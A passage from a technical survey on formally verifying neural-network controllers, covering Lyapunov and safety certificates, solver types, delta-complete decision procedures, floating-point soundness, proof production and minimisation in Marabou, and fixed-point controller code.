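V(x) = max(0, min(x − 0.5, 2 − x), x − 2.5).

Now V(x) ≤ 0 only between 0 and 0.5 and between 2 and 2.5. From either interval, the system moves to a state between 0 and 0.5, so the solver finds no violation. The controller did not have to change, because the system never reaches 2.95 from its starting states.

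The loop is not guaranteed to end, since retraining can remove one violation and create another, but for the spacecraft it produced a controller with a certificate for both safety and arrival. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* also describes attempts at the same docking problem with reachable sets and with a grid of cells. The team could not find a sequence of reachable sets that ended inside the goal. The grid contained cycles, so the proof could not rule out the spacecraft circling forever, and finer cells made the cycles longer.

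### Which solver checks the certificate

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check certificates with GPU-based bound propagation. One of its main examples is a Lyapunov function V, which proves that the system converges to an equilibrium. V must be 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. It must also shrink by a fixed fraction κ at each step, but only within the set where V(x) < ρ.

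The verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, and that set is rarely a box. Requiring V to shrink throughout a surrounding box B would reject many valid certificates. Li and colleagues instead check that every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x' lies in B.

States outside the set pass the check by satisfying the first alternative. x' must also lie in B, because the check covers only that box. The verifier then applies branch and bound, splitting B itself.

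The three kinds of solver have different limits:

- SMT solvers such as dReal accept nonlinear physics and smooth activation functions directly, but dReal was already slow on the unrolled loops with 50 and 75 ReLUs.
- Mixed-integer solvers handled 300 ReLUs over 15 steps. They need piecewise linear functions, so a tool such as OVERT has to enclose all the others first.
- Bound propagation accepts sines, products and most activation functions, but relies on splitting the state space.

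Li and colleagues argue in their tutorial that the first two methods scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs, but the tutorial does not compare the running times of all three on the same certificates. The best evidence for bound propagation comes from the 2025 verification competition, where α,β-CROWN solved every question about safety and stability certificates. The systems in those questions had at most six state variables. Six may be close to the limit for methods that split the state space into boxes, since the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

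Bound propagation can also be used in training, because the bounds depend smoothly enough on the weights for gradient descent to improve them directly. Training can then aim for a provable certificate over whole boxes instead of correcting isolated counterexamples. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that this produced a model five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

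### Proving the physics by hand

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use a human-guided proof to establish long-term safety. An engineer proves that a control envelope is safe using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving properties of programs that interact with differential equations. The envelope defines the set of actions permitted in each state. A network verifier then checks that the controller always chooses a permitted action.

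Their running example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only if the car could still brake in time afterwards. A car closing at speed v that can brake at rate B needs a distance of v²/(2B), which is 10 metres for a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared. The proof uses the invariant that the gap is always large enough for full braking to prevent a crash.

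The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks this proof, which holds for unlimited time and at every moment between control decisions. The network verifier then only has to check whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any state within the invariant. This query is open-loop and uses a single copy of the network, but its answer covers the whole closed loop. The earlier ACAS Xu proofs were also open-loop, but nobody had shown that the properties they proved would together prevent collisions.

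The permitted actions usually depend on nonlinear expressions such as v², but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a method that extends complete linear verifiers to polynomial constraints without losing completeness. They applied it to cruise control, airborne collision avoidance and steering under uncertainty. They report that existing closed-loop tools could not give guarantees for unlimited time because of approximation errors.

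The proof about the envelope does not depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid after retraining, and only the network query has to run again. But someone has to find an envelope and prove it safe, which is harder for a quadrotor than for a car in one lane. A safe controller can also fail the check if it relies on actions that the envelope forbids.

### State dimension, horizon and network size

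The number of neurons in a query predicts its running time badly, as a comparison of the largest queries shows.

| Property | Solver | Starting states | ReLUs × steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum stays above an angle | OVERT | one small box | 50 × 25 = 1,250 | 77 s |
| Cart stays near the origin | OVERT | one small box | 300 × 15 = 4,500 | under 9 min |
| Spacecraft slows down or approaches | Marabou with a mixed-integer solver | 71 regions covering the whole area | 40 × 12 = 480 | up to 72 min per region |
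| Aurora eventually lowers its rate | Marabou | any history of poor conditions | 48 × 5 = 240 | 4.5 h |

The smallest query took the longest. The solvers and computers differ, but the starting states probably explain much of the gap. The cart starts in a box only 0.1 wide in each variable, so bounds can fix most phases in advance. k-induction must cover states the system may never visit, which leaves more phases open. Katz and colleagues saw the same effect on ACAS Xu when they widened the input box.

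Larger networks take longer to verify when everything else stays the same. On the cart, four times as many neurons raised the time for computing reachable sets from under four minutes to over 18 hours, and the time for the direct query about sevenfold at most. The number of state variables had less effect on OVERT's running time. The six-variable cruise-control system, run for 55 steps, took only 1.24 times as long as the two-variable pendulum with the larger network, run for 25 steps. However, both started from small boxes of initial states. A certificate has to hold over a whole region of the state space, where each extra variable adds much more computation.

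A long horizon is a reason to prefer certificates. In the pole-balancing benchmark that no reachability tool fully solved, the controller acts 500 times. Unrolling would need 500 copies of the network, while proving that a Lyapunov function V shrinks by at least 2 per cent per step would mean checking only one step. After 500 steps, V would be at most 0.98^500, or about 0.00004, of its starting value.

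## Whether the solvers' answers can be trusted

When a one-step proof covers every later step, a mistake in it affects them all. Most fast solvers work in floating point, which rounds every intermediate result to about 16 digits. SMT solvers traditionally use exact fractions, which are often slower but make their answers to linear problems exactly correct for the mathematical model. However, fractions can't represent every solution to a nonlinear problem. For example, the smallest x with x² ≤ 2 is −√2, which is irrational.

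### What delta-completeness promises

SMC uses a floating-point convex solver, so Shoukry and colleagues promise an exact answer only up to a tolerance δ. A δ-relaxation of a formula replaces each constraint f(x) ≤ 0 with f(x) ≤ δ_i and each h(x) = 0 with |h(x)| ≤ δ_i, where the δ_i add up to at most δ. A delta-complete procedure gives one of two answers:

- "satisfiable", meaning that some δ-relaxation has a solution;
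- "unsatisfiable", meaning that the original formula has none.

If the original formula has no solution but a relaxation of it does, the procedure may correctly return either result. Shoukry and colleagues consider this acceptable because a system whose safety depends on such a small relaxation is not robust.

The idea comes from *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012), which proves that a numerical method can provide this guarantee. Suppose we want to know whether g(x) = 0 somewhere in a bounded region. The method calculates g to within δ/8 at points close enough together that g changes by at most δ/4 between them. If any calculated value is below δ/2 in absolute value, the true absolute value is below 5δ/8, so the relaxed constraint holds at that point. If all the calculated absolute values are at least δ/2, the true ones are at least 3δ/8 at these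 points and at least δ/8 elsewhere in the region, so g is never zero there.

In a safety check, the formula describes a violation, so "unsatisfiable" means that the system is safe. A delta-complete solver can therefore raise a false alarm, but it cannot wrongly prove a system safe. In the running example, the next state x' never exceeds 1. With both neurons inactive and x = 1, loosening h2 = 0 to h2 = 0.25 gives x' = 1.5, so δ = 0.25 would already allow a false alarm for the target of 1.5. With δ = 0.000001, a false alarm is no longer possible for that target, but it is still possible for a target of 1.000001. The weight of 2 on h2 doubles the effect of the loosening, and in a deep network the effect can grow from layer to layer. An engineer can detect such a false alarm by running the controller on the reported state, but still won't know whether the system is safe.

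The guarantee assumes that the convex solver's error is at most δ. If the solver stops early and reports a total violation above δ for a proposal that has a solution, SMC learns a clause that excludes this solution and may then call an unsafe system safe.

Shoukry and colleagues support this assumption with a theorem that a standard optimisation method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum in exact arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic limits the accuracy to a level that is proportional to the machine precision, about 10^−16, and depends weakly on the problem. They assume that δ is above this limit, but the algorithm does not check this for each convex program. Shortening the clauses preserves delta-completeness under the same assumption.

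Wrong clauses would be especially harmful in Sun and colleagues' method for the LiDAR robot. The method reuses recorded conflicts, so one numerical error could remove several real moves from the graph.

### Networks that exploit rounding

Several teams have shown that rounding can lead to false proofs. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks with hidden behaviour that a mixed-integer verifier missed because of rounding. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, also attacked ordinary trained networks. They searched for images that a complete verifier had declared safe against small changes, but for which such a change altered the answer when the network was run.

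An exact solver would not remove this second problem, because the network itself also runs in floating point. In double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 equals 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 equals 1. A neuron that adds these three numbers can therefore produce different outputs on two machines that add them in different orders, whereas a verifier that uses real arithmetic always gets a sum of 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to build networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. They could fool every verifier they tested. They argue that bounding what a deployed network computes is much harder than bounding its exact output.

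Someone has to design such networks deliberately, so these attacks provide little evidence of how often rounding causes false proofs for ordinary controllers. They matter most when an engineer verifies a network from an untrusted source.

### How an infeasible program leaves a record

A reported counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. For a claim of safety, the solver has to supply a proof that can be checked. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, so for linear constraints the solver can supply the weights as the proof.

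In the running example, suppose h1 is inactive and h2 is active. The next state is then 3x − 4, and the target x' ≥ 1.5 requires 3x ≥ 5.5. The inactive neuron requires x ≤ 1. With both inequalities written in the same direction, the constraints are

x ≤ 1 and −3x ≤ −5.5.

Three times the first inequality plus the second gives 0 ≤ −2.5, which is false. The record consists of the two multipliers, 3 and 1. However the solver found them, a checker only has to confirm that they are not negative, that x cancels out and that the right-hand side is below zero.

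Small rounding errors in the multipliers do not necessarily invalidate the record. If the solver returns 2.9999999999 instead of 3, a term of −0.0000000001x remains on the left. Because x lies between 0 and 3, this term is far too small to make up the difference of 2.5.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such records to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They use a version of the lemma in which every variable has a lower and an upper bound, so a checker can handle leftover terms in this way.

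### Recording a whole search

One vector of multipliers shows that one linear program is infeasible. Marabou also splits neurons into their two phases, so the full proof is a tree with a branch for each phase and a contradiction at the end of every path.

Isac and colleagues illustrate this with two ReLUs in a row. The inputs satisfy 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, the first neuron has input t1 = x1 − x2, the second has input t2 = −2h1, and the output is h2. The question is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

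| Phases | Contradiction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 inactive | t1 ≤ 0, but x1 − x2 is at least 1 | multipliers for the equations |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | h2 = 0, but the target needs h2 ≥ 0.25 | the name of the variable h2 |
| both active | t2 ≥ 0, but −2(x1 − x2) is at most −2 | multipliers for the equations |

Marabou also tightens bounds during the search, often thousands of times. Storing a proof of every new bound would take too much memory, so Isac and colleagues keep one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and update them as the bounds change. Some bounds follow from the ReLU rather than from a linear equation. For instance, if a ReLU's input is at most 5, its output is also at most 5. The proof stores these bounds as lemmas, each with the rule that justifies it.

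The checker goes through the tree, confirms that each split covers both phases, and checks every lemma and leaf. This takes only simple arithmetic without division. The tree can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. If a method always produced short proofs of safety, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Marabou reported that 113 of 180 ACAS Xu questions had no counterexample. Its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and 77 of them failed the check. A single failed leaf leaves a property unproved, and the failures affected 16 of the 113 questions. The team passed all 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with exact arithmetic, which confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. For these networks, rounding had therefore damaged some of the proof records without making any verdict wrong. Using an exact solver only for the few leaves that fail is also much faster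 than using one for the whole search.

Recording the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average. However, the team had switched off parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, which may have slowed the solver further. The proofs also omit pre-processing, so the checker would miss a mistake made before the search began.

The checker is itself a program and could contain bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote a checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that it accepts only valid proofs. Users no longer have to trust Marabou or its original C++ checker, but they do have to trust Imandra and the translation of the network into constraints.

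### Making the proofs smaller

Many of the lemmas that Marabou stores are not used in the final contradictions. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* starts at a leaf of the search tree and traces which lemmas its contradiction uses, then which earlier lemmas those depend on. It deletes the unused lemmas once the search has finished with that part of the tree, which also saves memory.

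The algorithm then removes lemmas that the proof uses but does not need. Suppose a weighted sum must be below zero and is at most −2, with one of its bounds coming from a lemma. If going back to the original, looser bound raises the sum by 1, the sum is still at most −1, so the proof does not need the lemma. The algorithm removes the lemmas with the smallest effects first. A possible drawback is that removing lemmas reduces the margin that protects the proof against rounding errors.

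A variant of the algorithm first tries to remove lemmas that depend on many others. The table shows its average results on the questions that all versions solved. Size is the number of leaves and lemmas, and times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Verification before | Verification after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 266 | 288 | 66 | 8 |
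| cersyve (control certificates) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 87 | 105 | 14 | 3 |
| CORA (digits) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,278 | 1,406 | 1,633 | 365 |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,847 | 61 | 60 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | 15 | 16 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Proofs became 37 to 82 per cent smaller. Verification took up to 20 per cent longer, but the time saved in checking often outweighed this. On the CORA questions, checking had taken longer than finding the proof.

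Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. With 16 GB of memory and five hours per question, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu questions and solved the other 123. Deleting only the unused lemmas eliminated these failures and raised the number solved to 151. The variant in the table produced smaller proofs but solved only 140.

### What a checkable proof costs today

In 2022, Isac and colleagues knew of no network verifier other than Marabou that produced proofs, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* still describes only a handful of attempts to do so. PICID also produces proofs.

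Requiring a proof slows verification mainly because it limits the choice of solver, while recording the proof adds comparatively little time. The best tools in the 2025 competition needed less than two minutes for any ACAS Xu question, while proof-producing Marabou left 29 of 180 unsolved after five hours. The hardware was very different, since Marabou ran on a single processor, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On the control certificates in cersyve, Marabou solved 11 of the 12 questions within 2 GB of memory, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. The minimisation study included every competition benchmark on which proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably well, and none of them has a large image network. Tests by Katz and colleagues showed that general SMT solvers with exact arithmetic are slower still.

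The competition found no wrong answers from α,β-CROWN, which is reassuring, but a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN could in principle record its proofs for checking, because the α and β values for a refuted branch amount to a dual solution, much like Farkas multipliers. A checker could repeat the calculation for each branch with careful rounding, though a large search would produce a great many branches to check.

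SMC is also well suited to producing proofs. Shoukry and colleagues call each learned clause a certificate, but it only lists the constraints that conflict, so a checker would have to solve the convex program again. If the constraints are linear, SMC could store Farkas multipliers with each clause. Many SAT solvers can already record why a set of clauses has no solution. For the running example, the proof would consist of four sets of multipliers and a short Boolean argument. With such proofs, at least the "unsatisfiable" answers would no longer depend on assuming that the solver's error is at most δ.

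### Controllers that run in finite precision

A correct proof about a network that computes with real numbers may not hold for the deployed network, which computes with finite precision. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) closes this gap for some controllers, with safety guarantees for unlimited time. It builds on the earlier method of checking a network against a control envelope that an engineer has proved safe by hand.

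Some envelopes are safe only in exact arithmetic. For example, suppose a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a new speed v towards it every T seconds, and the envelope allows any v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic, the robot never hits the wall. But if every command comes out too high by a small δ, even a robot told to stop moves forward by Tδ every period and eventually crashes. Braking earlier only delays the crash, because the robot can never move back.

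Allowing negative speeds and requiring p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0 solves this problem. At the wall, the robot must then choose a speed of −δ or less, so an error of up to δ cannot make it hit the wall.

Teuber and colleagues describe robustness as a game in which one player picks an action the envelope allows and the other disturbs the sensor reading, the calculation or the motor command. The envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. Before verifying a network, an engineer can test for robustness by checking a condition on a single step. If the condition fails, the envelope may still be robust, because the failure may occur in a state the system never reaches.

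The network query then includes the error as an extra variable. For a network f that controls the robot, the verifier checks that

p − T(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0 for every p ≥ 0 and every ε between −δ and δ.

This is still a one-step query about the ideal network. The last stage uses Daisy, a tool that generates fixed-point code, which stores each number as an integer with a set position for the binary point. Daisy chooses the number of bits so that the code's output stays within δ of the ideal network's. When a simple formula controlled the robot, errors of up to 0.25 were safe, so Daisy could use at most 17 bits instead of 32. This cut the running time from 68 processor cycles to 30.

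The team applied the method to four networks for cruise control and for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft.

| Controller | ReLUs | Verified without errors | Verified with errors | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 256 | 2 min | 9 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 256 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| "Do not climb" advisory | 270 | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h |
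| "Do not descend" advisory | 270 | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h |

The envelope from the earlier work on continuous cruise control was not robust because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate, so the team had to revise it and prove it safe again. For controllers that choose between a few actions, any rounding error near a boundary can change the choice, so the proof has to show that both choices are safe there.

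The savings were much smaller on these networks than for the robot. Using different numbers of bits for different variables saved 2 to 6 per cent of the bits and hardly changed the running time.

The guarantee still depends on several large programs. The network verifier relies on nnenum, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X uses Mathematica for some of its arithmetic. Marabou could perhaps handle the linear queries that now go to nnenum and provide proofs for them, but Teuber and colleagues did not try this.
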